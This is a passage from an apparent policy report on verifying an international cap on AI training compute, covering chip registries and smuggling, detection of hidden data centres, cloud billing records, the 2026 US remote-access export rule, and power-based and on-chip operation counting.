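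Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. An agreement that gave inspectors access to the five American companies would therefore cover most of the world's AI computing power.

*How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the stock of chips to specific facilities, using permits, company documents and satellite images. Epoch AI's totals can also include chips that aren't running yet, because it mostly counts a chip when the vendor records the revenue. That can happen when the chip reaches a server maker, weeks or months before anyone switches it on. The headline totals exclude unsold chips in the vendors' warehouses.

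Most of the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents are not secret. Epoch AI's category of "other" owners includes neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which has 850 megawatts of data centre capacity, national laboratories, and companies that buy chips for their own use. But the size of this category is uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, and the correction removed about 1 million H100-equivalents from "other", enough computing power for many frontier training runs.

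### Evidence on smuggling

Some of the missing chips are certainly in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000, so the low end of the range is based on documented cases and the rest allows for undetected smuggling.

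Trade statistics support the idea that the flow of smuggled chips is large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, and Epoch AI says only that the gap is consistent with smuggling. An older, weaker estimate comes from the American think tank CNAS (2025), which found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The total stock on offer was perhaps 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warned that the sellers' figures were probably unreliable.

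On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of a California server business, whom they accuse of routing more than $300 million of servers to China using false paperwork. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a system for authorising chips over mobile networks, notes that investigators in this and similar cases worked from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips had left. A training run lasts a few months, so it could finish before anyone knew the chips were missing.

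### From missing chips to hidden compute

A verifier can turn an incomplete count into a limit on what a cheat could have:

hidden chips ≤ M − V

If the factories could have made at most M chips and inspectors have verified V of them, then at most M − V chips are missing. This limit holds wherever the missing chips are, so a factory count is useful even against an adversary who hides them well.

Epoch AI's figures leave 4.5 million H100-equivalents unaccounted for if "verified" means that a chip's owner is known, and about 17 million if it means that the building is known. If Epoch AI has overestimated how many chips Google has made for itself, the total and Google's count are too high by the same amount, so the number of chips without a known owner stays the same. An error in how Nvidia's sales divide among its customers would change that number, because it moves chips between a named owner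 and the group without one.

For a cap, the remainder has to be very small. One H100 running at its full 8-bit speed for a year performs about 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The number of chips that could reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP in a year is therefore

10^26 / (6.2 × 10^22) ≈ 1,600.

Exceeding the cap within a year would take about 8,000 H100s at 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format. To be certain that nobody could do so in secret, inspectors would have to account for all but 1,600 of some 20 million H100-equivalents, or 99.99% of the stock. With the more realistic figure of 8,000, they would need to account for 99.96%. The present count has reached 78%, and it records only who owns the chips. Grunewald told Transformer that single smuggled shipments can contain 10,000 GPUs. If those were H100s, one shipment would be enough to exceed the cap even at ordinary efficiency.

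As software improves, the chip registry must become even more accurate. Once algorithmic efficiency has quadrupled, a developer needs only 400 H100s running at full speed for a year to match the best model the cap originally allowed. A registry that was just accurate enough when the treaty began would then be missing four times as many chips as the developer needs.

Given these numbers, a strict guarantee looks unattainable for chips already in circulation. A higher cap would let inspectors lose track of proportionally more chips, up to 16,000 H100s at 10^27 FLOP. Inspectors could also account for more of the missing chips by searching for buildings where they might be running. And because old chips wear out and become outdated, a registry that began with this year's production would cover most of the world's computing power within several years, even if inspectors never found the older chips.

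### Owners and users

With a perfect registry, inspectors would know the location and owner of every chip and could immediately rule out most owners. Anyone with fewer than 1,600 H100-equivalents could not exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP in a year on their own hardware at 8-bit speed, however good their software was.

A chip count would be almost no help in verifying whether the largest owners had kept to a limit on training compute. Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. If it could use them all for one training run at 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 14 hours. In practice Google divides its chips among AI research, search, advertising and cloud customers, and a registry does not show how many go to each.

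The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, and Epoch AI attributes those chips to the cloud companies. A Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing any, a practice that new American rules on remote access try to restrict. Fleet Intelligence records where each GPU is and how busy it is. The usage data could help an inspector estimate how many operations a GPU performed, but a GPU can be just as busy answering customers' questions as training a model.

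## Finding data centres that were never declared

A large cluster of unregistered chips needs a building, a continuous supply of electricity and cooling equipment, all of which leave traces. Inspectors can look for some of these traces by satellite, without anyone's permission. But smaller clusters leave smaller traces, and a small enough data centre looks like a hotel or a supermarket from outside. The detection floor is the size below which searchers cannot reliably find an undeclared facility.

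### Why the search fails first

*How to Catch a GPU*, which Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory published in July 2026, tries to work out where that floor lies. It starts from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. Verifiers then have to stop monitored facilities from doing forbidden work, make sure new chips go only to monitored facilities, and find existing chips outside the system.

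Koopmanschap and Barten consider how each verification task changes as a violation requires less compute. Monitoring known facilities becomes more expensive, because more of them have enough compute for a violation, but not impossible. Inspectors monitor each chip separately and can cut the power to the whole building as a last resort. Control over new chips depends on a small number of factories, and governments could halt production if necessary. A secret chip factory might become practical if simpler chips were enough for a violation, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

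The search for hidden clusters has no fallback of this kind, so Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that it fails first. Their conclusion rests partly on the assumption that the best available controls on known chips and new chips are technically sufficient. Today's registries and location checks fall well short of that. Still, inspectors can send more people to a known building they distrust, but they don't know where to look for a hidden one.

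Two of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare contain no measures for finding hidden facilities.

### What a cluster looks like at four sizes

*How to Catch a GPU* assumes roughly 1 kilowatt for each H100-equivalent and describes how the outside of a facility changes with its size. The last column of the table adds how much training each cluster could do in a year in a 16-bit format at 40% utilisation.

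| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling visible outside | Ordinary sites that look or consume alike | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large arrays of cooling towers or chillers | Smelters, the bigger cryptocurrency mines | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a water-cooled chiller plant | Paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital campuses | 1.2 × 10^26 |
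| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size commercial premises | 1.2 × 10^24 |

Cooling equipment is the best clue visible from above. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but gives off 10 MW of heat, usually through tall cooling towers on the ground or a large water-chilling plant. Such equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents gives off ten times as much heat, and Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide.

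A data centre of 1,000 H100-equivalents doesn't need cooling towers. The operator can use air-cooled chillers, which are long metal boxes on the roof or beside the building. Buildings with central chillers account for 19% of American commercial floor space. At 100 H100-equivalents, the whole facility fits into a 12-metre container, with cooling units of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but that doesn't help when there is nothing unusual to see. They also need access to the airspace, which a state hiding a data centre can refuse. These building statistics are American, so searchers in another country would have to establish what is normal there.

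Inspectors have to find smaller clusters if the cap is stricter or algorithms become more efficient. Four of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include a hard cap on training, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. On the table's assumptions, reaching 10^27 FLOP within a year takes about 80 MW, which is hard to overlook. Reaching 10^26 takes about 8 MW, and 10^24 takes 80 kW, less than the container draws.

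More efficient chips also make undeclared data centres harder to find. Satellites detect heat and cooling equipment, neither of which depends directly on how many operations the chips perform. If a new chip did twice as many operations per watt as an H100, a 10 MW building could hold the equivalent of 20,000 H100s instead of 10,000 and look the same from above.

### The evidence for a 10 MW floor

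*How to Catch a GPU* puts the smallest data centre that satellites can detect at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. The main evidence comes from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres from satellite data. It identified every data centre above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). The notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

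Four misses are weak evidence on which to base a treaty. Because the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the result is as consistent with a detection floor of 4 MW as with one of 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this single analysis, which shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but not that it is impossible below that. Their argument about cooling towers is separate evidence for a change somewhere between 1 and 10 MW, and probably the better reason to take the figure seriously.

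In another respect, 10 MW may be too optimistic, because finding a data centre somewhere in a large country is harder than recognising one in a picture. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI expects its search to miss the most obscure sites and warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of AI compute. That 100 MW figure is ten times the supposed floor, and the search covers a country where reporters and planning records are easy to consult. However, Epoch AI has concentrated on the largest sites, so its gaps don't show what a thorough search would miss.

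Searchers also have to deal with false alarms. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, with 70% confidence. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use the estimate, note that it is probably too low because it misses Chinese facilities and many that companies run for themselves. The estimate for data centres above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000. The number above 1 MW must lie between these two counts, and nobody has given a more precise figure.

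Suppose a hidden cluster of about 1 MW sits among 10,000 ordinary data centres, and a screening method flags the hidden one with 90% probability but also wrongly flags 2% of the ordinary ones. The searchers then have about 200 false leads and at most one real one, so any given lead has less than a 0.5% chance of being right. Visiting 200 sites would strain a treaty, and that count excludes other buildings the method might flag, such as hospitals and supermarkets. If the cluster were larger and only 1,000 ordinary data centres were of comparable size, the same method would produce about 20 false leads, which inspectors could visit if the host country let them in.

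### Electricity and heat

AI chips in a training cluster run day and night, so the site's electricity demand stays nearly flat, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Utility records can reveal this pattern even if the building looks ordinary. A flat load of 10 MW stands out, but it could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a factory that never stops production. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The method also requires the utility's cooperation, and it misses sites that generate their own power, which may become common even among legal data centres.

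Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest going a step further and converting a site's energy use into an estimate of the operations it performed. At 1 kilowatt per H100 and 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format, 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 / (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 kilowatt-seconds,

or about 70 gigawatt-hours. The weakness is that software can change the conversion. In Nvidia's 8-bit test, each H100 worked more than twice as fast as this sum assumes, so if the chips drew similar power in both cases, 70 gigawatt-hours could correspond to more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Electricity is therefore better evidence that a large cluster exists than of how much training it has done, and Wasil and colleagues themselves expect coarse measurements to reveal only large violations.

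They consider infrared images particularly promising, because the heat from chips is hard to mask. Scher and Thiergart add that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, which would help distinguish it from an office. They rate both visual and infrared satellite searches as feasible within a year. But they doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, so a person would still have to go inside.

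Other sensors have narrower uses. The heavy traffic between chips in a training run stays inside the building, so an outsider could intercept only modest, irregular traffic, such as a dataset arriving. Instruments that detect vibration from fans and compressors can help with underground sites but must be close by, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country.

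### Purchases and people

Building a data centre leaves records before the site uses any power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) notes that data centres need many specialised components besides AI chips, so suppliers' public statements and private documents could reveal a hidden one. Customs officers can look for a surge in imports beyond what a region's declared facilities would need. Banks can report unusual purchases, as they already do for money laundering. Wasil and colleagues describe a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million.

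Undeclared chips may also be hidden in a building that inspectors already visit. Baker's earlier *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers secret rooms and parts of a declared data centre that supposedly contain no chips. He suggests borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check a nuclear facility's layout against the design its owner has declared.

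Insiders may know about a site that no instrument can detect. Wasil and colleagues propose legal protection and payment for whistleblowers, following the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million of a $415 million settlement. A secretive government could stop its employees from contacting foreign inspectors, so the proposal also includes regular in-person interviews. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) puts covert projects in a separate group in its catalogue of 28 verification mechanisms.

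The chance of a leak depends on how many people know. If each has an independent 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^n,

where n is the number of people. That is 99% for 500 people, 39% for 50 and 10% for 10. Real employees don't decide independently, and a government would choose the most loyal ones, so the true figures are probably lower. Even so, human sources may lose less of their value than satellites do as clusters shrink. A project with 1,000 chips needs fewer technicians than one with 100,000, but it still needs people who know how to train an advanced model, and their colleagues elsewhere might notice if they stopped publishing or changed jobs.

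### Deliberate concealment

The 10 MW floor applies to facilities that nobody is trying to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state seriously tries to conceal them. Koopmanschap and Barten call this range highly uncertain and the subject under-researched. One hidden site at the upper end could perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

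In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge the seabed a comparatively unlikely place to hide a data centre, because building and maintaining a large cluster there would be difficult and conspicuous.

Combining detection methods helps, though perhaps less than it would if they failed independently. Suppose satellites have a 60% chance of finding a certain site, electricity records 50% and human sources 40%. If the three fail independently, the chance that all of them miss the site is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12, so searchers have an 88% chance of finding it. But a government determined to hide a site will work against all three methods at once. If electricity records and human sources succeed only at sites that satellites would have found anyway, the combined chance is still 60%.

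Intelligence services may do considerably better than these estimates from public research suggest, but public information is not enough to judge how much better. They can recruit informants, intercept communications, place sensors near a suspected site, and compare the results with purchase records that outside researchers never see. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop and deploy their own means of monitoring AI compute, which suggests that it does not consider the present means adequate. A service that finds a hidden cluster also has to decide whether to show its evidence to other treaty members, since doing so may expose an informant. It could instead use the evidence to request an inspection, if the treaty allows inspections of undeclared sites.

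### How much could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that have no named owner, leaving about a million untraced. They treat this as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, because a million H100-equivalents in one place would draw about a gigawatt, which would be hard to hide. A cheat would more plausibly split them up, for example among 100 sites of 10,000 each.

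The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic in Plan A, its proposal for a joint American and Chinese system of AI regulation. Scott Alexander, who helped write the proposal, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group thinks the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A reader's comment under a follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, quotes the underlying estimate. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal and both sides acted competently, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which, according to a reply, does not account for later detection. That figure fits the percentages only if the world has more than 100 million H100-equivalents by then, about five times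 the stock at the end of 2025.

According to the follow-up post, members of the group had different intuitions about this estimate and remain substantially uncertain. Smuggling also gives some reason to doubt the low percentages, since Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China is already about 3% of the 2025 world total. But the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because many smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres, which a treaty would open to inspectors, while the AI Futures figure concerns chips that a government is actively hiding.

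Even tracing 98.5% of chips would not be enough to enforce a cap of 10^26 FLOP, because about 300,000 H100-equivalents of today's stock would remain untraced. If one developer could use them all for a single run at 40% utilisation, it would reach the cap in about ten days. The AI Futures Project accepts a remainder of this size because it wants to keep any secret project far behind the legal ones, which would have almost all the world's chips. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project calculated a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A fixed cap would also hold back the legal projects, so they would not have the same growing lead.

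## Monitoring declared data centres and cloud customers

To check a limit on training runs, a verifier has to know who used the chips, for how long, and for what. A chip count doesn't show this, and the largest owners rent many of their chips to other firms. Cloud providers' billing records already show the customer and the hours, but finding out what the chips were used for takes technical checks, most of which are still experimental.

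### What a cloud provider already knows

A cloud provider rents out computing power by the hour, so it records who is paying, which type of chip they use, how many and for how long. It also knows how the chips are connected, because it runs the network. It learns all this without looking at the customer's code or data. Training a large model usually requires many chips on one fast network, while running a finished model often requires only small separate groups.

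These records are enough to calculate an upper bound. If a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 90 days, the invoice shows 4.32 million chip-hours. At the H100's full speed in 8-bit arithmetic,

C ≤ (4.32 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is the most any software could have got out of the rented chips. At 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format, the customer would have performed about 6 × 10^24 operations. Both figures are well below a cap of 10^26 FLOP, so there is no need to find out what the chips were doing.

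By the same arithmetic, reaching 10^26 FLOP takes at least 14 million H100-hours. A regulator could exempt customers that stay far below this figure and require a workload report for the others. The report would give the customer's legal identity and owner, the type of chips, the chip-hours, the largest group of chips on one fast network, and the purpose of the work. The provider can supply everything except the purpose from its own records.

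The bound is too loose to show whether the biggest customers have exceeded a compute cap. Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B would trigger a report, even though the run used less than half the compute such a cap would allow.

Billing records are also fairly trustworthy, because the provider and the customer have opposite interests. A provider that records too few hours loses money, and a customer will complain about too many. That safeguard disappears when a company trains models on its own chips, as Google does, since there is no invoice. The verifier would then need scheduling logs of which program ran on which chips, and only the company under inspection would keep them. The problem is similar but milder when a provider owns a stake in its customer.

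### One customer, several providers

Suppose a developer has accounts with four providers and uses 4 million H100-hours at each. No single account could have produced more than 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so every provider would truthfully report a customer far below the cap. Together, the accounts could have produced 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Only someone who sees all four accounts can add up their hours. A central register could do this if providers reported customers well before they reached 14 million hours. With a reporting limit of 1.4 million hours, a developer would have to split the work among more than ten accounts to stay unreported. The lower limit would also cover many more ordinary customers, who would have to explain their computing use to a regulator for no benefit.

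Whoever runs the register would also need to know when several accounts belong to the same developer. The accounts may be in the names of subsidiaries, contractors or resellers, and a provider that sells through a reseller may never learn who uses the chips. Banks face the same problem with money laundering and deal with it by asking who ultimately owns and controls each customer. That works reasonably well where company ownership is on record, but badly elsewhere.

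Adding up the compute across cloud accounts gives a safe upper bound on the largest possible training run, but may overstate it. Whether chips at different providers can train a single model depends partly on the speed of the connections between them.

### The American rule on remote access

The US government now requires some of these customer checks outside its territory. Its export rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which administers export controls, says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

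American rules had stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but the companies could apparently still rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there served customers in China.

The central provision requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of capacity to companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers companies based elsewhere if their ultimate parent is based in a restricted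 country. Officials decide on applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions don't apply.

The threshold equals about 750 H100s, but National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 B300s exceed it. Earlier BIS guidance, from May 2025, directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 MW, whereas a cluster of 750 H100s draws less than 1 MW. Satellites cannot reliably pick out a cluster that small, but customer records can reveal it if the data centre itself is known.

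The threshold would be low enough to support a cap of 10^26 FLOP. A customer just below the threshold would need just over a year to reach the cap, even on newer chips running at full speed in a 4-bit format.

An operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips between connected buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold covers linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. A digital link between the sites is enough. It is less clear what happens when a customer rents from unrelated operators whose sites aren't linked.

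Lawyers' summaries also leave some doubt about whether the threshold applies to each restricted company separately or to all of them together. Katten refers to capacity for a restricted company, while National Law Review refers to capacity for restricted companies. Two Chinese customers with 7 million TPP each at one site would exceed the threshold if it is collective, but not if it applies to each customer separately.

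The rule also covers customers from unrestricted countries if they train models for a restricted company, take part in training them or supply the company with models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A compute cap would need a similar provision, because a developer could otherwise avoid the cap by hiring a contractor to do the training.

### Who has to ask the questions

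Chip sellers must do most of the customer checking. A seller has to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, the government presumes that the seller knew about a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Data centres have a strong reason to cooperate, because they may not get any more chips if they keep their customers secret.

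Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know about their customers' customers and that existing contracts may not entitle them to ask. Katten advises operators to track how much capacity each customer group uses across linked sites, and to write audit and termination rights into their contracts. An operator that followed this advice would already have much of the information needed for a compute register.

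The rule applies to changes of use as well as to new shipments. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need authorisation if the operator later starts using them for a restricted customer above the threshold. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS also maintains that a 2023 control has always covered data centres where a restricted company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total compute. It encourages companies that understood the older control differently to report themselves.

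Separate provisions require licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will rent the chips. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must file monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities. The monthly reports could help fill a chip registry, since they record advanced chips entering countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

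The rule has large gaps as a model for verifying a compute cap. It doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. It measures how much capacity customers can use but doesn't limit how long they can use it. An American company can also rent any amount of capacity abroad for its own models, and a Chinese company can exceed the threshold if the supplier obtains a licence.

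BIS's legal authority is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

One exception in the rule shows why customer records aren't enough. It exempts capacity used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a website shows its users. Systems that generate text, images or software don't qualify. (Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available, because the rule's preamble suggests that operators of recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.) The supplier has to report the customer and the capacity, but the same chips could train a language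 model at night, so someone would have to check what they are used for.

### Recognising training from outside

Workload classification uses outside signals to infer what kind of work a group of chips is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so power draw and network traffic rise and fall together. In inference, which means running a finished model, the chips work in smaller groups and the load follows the users, who tend to be more active during the day. Researchers have recently used system-level readings from GPUs to distinguish training from inference.

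The distinction between training and inference is becoming less clear. Developers now often improve a model by having it produce many answers and training it on the results. For much of this process, the chips generate text just as they would for paying customers. A classifier could correctly label those hours as inference but fail to identify them as part of a training run.

Small error rates also matter at the scale of a large cloud company. If a provider has a million H100s and the classifier mistakes 1% of their work for something harmless, that 1% equals the work of 10,000 chips, enough to exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP within a year. Classification is therefore most useful for deciding which groups of chips to inspect more closely. For example, if it shows that a cluster declared as serving customers has behaved like a training cluster for six weeks, the inspector can ask for the records.

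### Estimating operations from power draw

A power meter can give a rough count of operations as well as a clue to the type of work. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher tested this on two linked V100s, an older type of Nvidia chip that developers once used for frontier models. The estimator had no access to the training code. In its simplest form it calculates

F ≈ (J − B × t) / e,

where J is the energy the chips used above their idle level, B is the fixed extra power that any job needs, t is the length of the job, and e is the energy per operation. The researcher found B and e by measuring jobs for which the number of operations was known.

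The test used 88 small training workloads that differed in model size and shape, text length and the number of texts per step. The researcher ran each workload ten times, then calibrated the estimator on two thirds of the workloads and tested it on the rest, using 200 random splits. Software that reads the dimensions of each calculation supplied the true number of operations.

An estimator that used power alone had a median error of 12.9%, while one that also used memory activity and traffic between the chips had a median error of 15.1%. A small neural network that used all three signals reduced the error to 10.4%. The result for power alone is encouraging for a treaty, because inspectors can attach a power meter without touching the connections between chips.

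The researcher then took the part of a dishonest developer and designed workloads to mislead the estimator. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst workload under-reported its operations by 41%. In that case the meter showed 59% of the true figure, so the true figure was

1 / 0.59 ≈ 1.7

times the reading. If a verifier read 10^26 FLOP, the developer could have performed up to 1.7 × 10^26. To be safe against an error of this size, the verifier could investigate every run with a reading above 5.9 × 10^25.

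A factor of 1.7 is no worse than the disagreement between honest estimates from public data, but it comes from a trial on only two chips. The same person designed the estimator and the attacks, and a government with more time and staff might build a better version of either. The trial is also weak evidence about a cluster of 20,000 chips, where cooling, networking and idle machines complicate the measurement.

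The number format may be a bigger problem, as it is when inspectors work from a whole site's electricity use. All the workloads used 16-bit arithmetic, the shortest format available on the V100s, and an estimator calibrated on them could miss more than half of the operations in an 8-bit run on newer chips. A cautious verifier would calibrate it on the most efficient format the chip supports, but would then overestimate the operations of anyone using a longer format.

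### Re-running declared work

A verifier can ask the developer what the chips did and check the claim, instead of estimating it from outside. Suppose a developer declares that a group of chips spent Tuesday answering customers' questions with a certain model. The verifier picks some of the questions at random, runs the same model on them on a trusted computer, and compares its answers with the developer's.

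For this to work, the developer must commit to its records before it learns which pieces the verifier will choose. It can do so without revealing them by handing over a hash, a short digital fingerprint that will no longer match the records if anyone alters them. Both sides must also accept the trusted computer, since it will briefly hold parts of a valuable model.

The results may not match exactly even if the developer is honest. Chips round off each result, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The verifier has to allow for these differences, but the tolerance must be small enough that a developer can't pass off a different calculation as the declared one.

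Re-running declared jobs can expose false records, but it can't detect work that was never declared. The verifier therefore also needs to compare the time the declared jobs should have taken with the time the chips were available. If the jobs account for only 70% of the hours on 30,000 H100s, the remaining chip time is equivalent to 9,000 H100s, enough to exceed 10^26 FLOP in a year at ordinary efficiency.

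Better software makes this comparison harder. If a developer finds a way to do its declared work in two thirds of the time and doesn't tell the verifier, it can use a third of its chips for something else. The power meter would still show the chips working, so the verifier would have to notice that they used more energy than the declared jobs required.

### Training transcripts and weight snapshots

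Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how to apply this idea to an entire training run. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory for an inspector to retrieve later. The developer would keep a training transcript, a record detailed enough to show how the run produced those weights. It would include the training data, the settings and copies of the model from different stages.

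The inspector retrieves snapshots from a sample of chips and asks the developer for the matching transcripts. The inspector can then repeat selected stretches of the training to check whether the recorded steps lead from one copy of the model to the next, and whether a snapshot fits between them. If both checks pass, the inspector can calculate the number of operations from the model size and amount of data in the transcript. A snapshot that matches no transcript is evidence of an undeclared run.

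Large training runs are easier to detect this way than small ones. If a run occupies 10,000 of a company's million chips, inspectors need about 300 randomly chosen snapshots taken during the run for a 95% chance of finding it, the same number as in a spot check to detect whether 1% of chips are missing. If it occupies 100,000 chips, they need about 30.

Shavit's design depends on on-chip software that the owner can't change, and on developers being unable to invent a convincing transcript for a model they trained differently. Shavit treats this second requirement as a variant of an open research problem called proof of learning. The design also relies on tracking the chip supply, because inspectors can't get a snapshot from a chip they don't know about.

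### Counting operations on the chip

The most direct check would be a meter inside the chip that counts operations and signs the total with a secret key. Inspectors would no longer have to assume a utilisation rate or infer the number format, and a developer's software improvements would make the count rise faster.

Nvidia's chips already report measurements such as power draw and memory activity to the computer that controls them. Those readings help engineers run a data centre, but the parties to a treaty need a count of calculations that stays reliable even if the chips' owner tries to falsify it. That requires protected circuits and cryptographic keys, which older chips may never have. The parties would also have to agree on whether to count calculations that a chip repeats to save memory.

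### Combining the checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) groups possible verification methods into six largely independent layers. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices attached to the chips, such as network taps, which record the data passing between chips, and power sensors. The other three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

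The layers are useful together because they fail for different reasons. If a state extracts a chip's secret key and forges its operation count, the power meter still records the chip's energy use. If someone tampers with the meter, the network traffic may not fit the declared job, and the engineers who run the cluster may know the truth. Suppose a chip's own count gives 5 × 10^25 FLOP for a run and the power reading suggests 9 × 10^25. Both figures are below a 10^26 cap, but an honest developer should be able to explain the difference, and inspectors can re-run parts of the work if the explanation is weak.

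Baker and colleagues caution that researchers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. The methods that exist today give the least precise information about a training run.

| Check | What it can establish | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and billing records | Who had the chips, and the most they could have done | Providers already keep them; the US rule requires some checks |
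| Workload classification | Whether the work resembles training | Early research |
| Power-based estimate | Roughly how many operations the chips performed | Small trial on two older chips |
| Re-running declared work | Whether sampled records are true | Possible on a small scale; needs a trusted computer and agreed tolerances |
| Transcripts and snapshots | Which training run produced a set of weights, and its operations | Design with unsolved problems |
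| Tamper-resistant on-chip meter | The number of operations | Needs new or modified chips |

A treaty that began soon would therefore rely mainly on billing records, inspectors and power meters. These could clear most cloud customers and identify very large undeclared runs at known sites. They could not reliably distinguish a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP from one of 1.1 × 10^26, so the parties would need either to set a wide safety margin or to tolerate runs slightly over the cap.

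### The same readings, a more capable model

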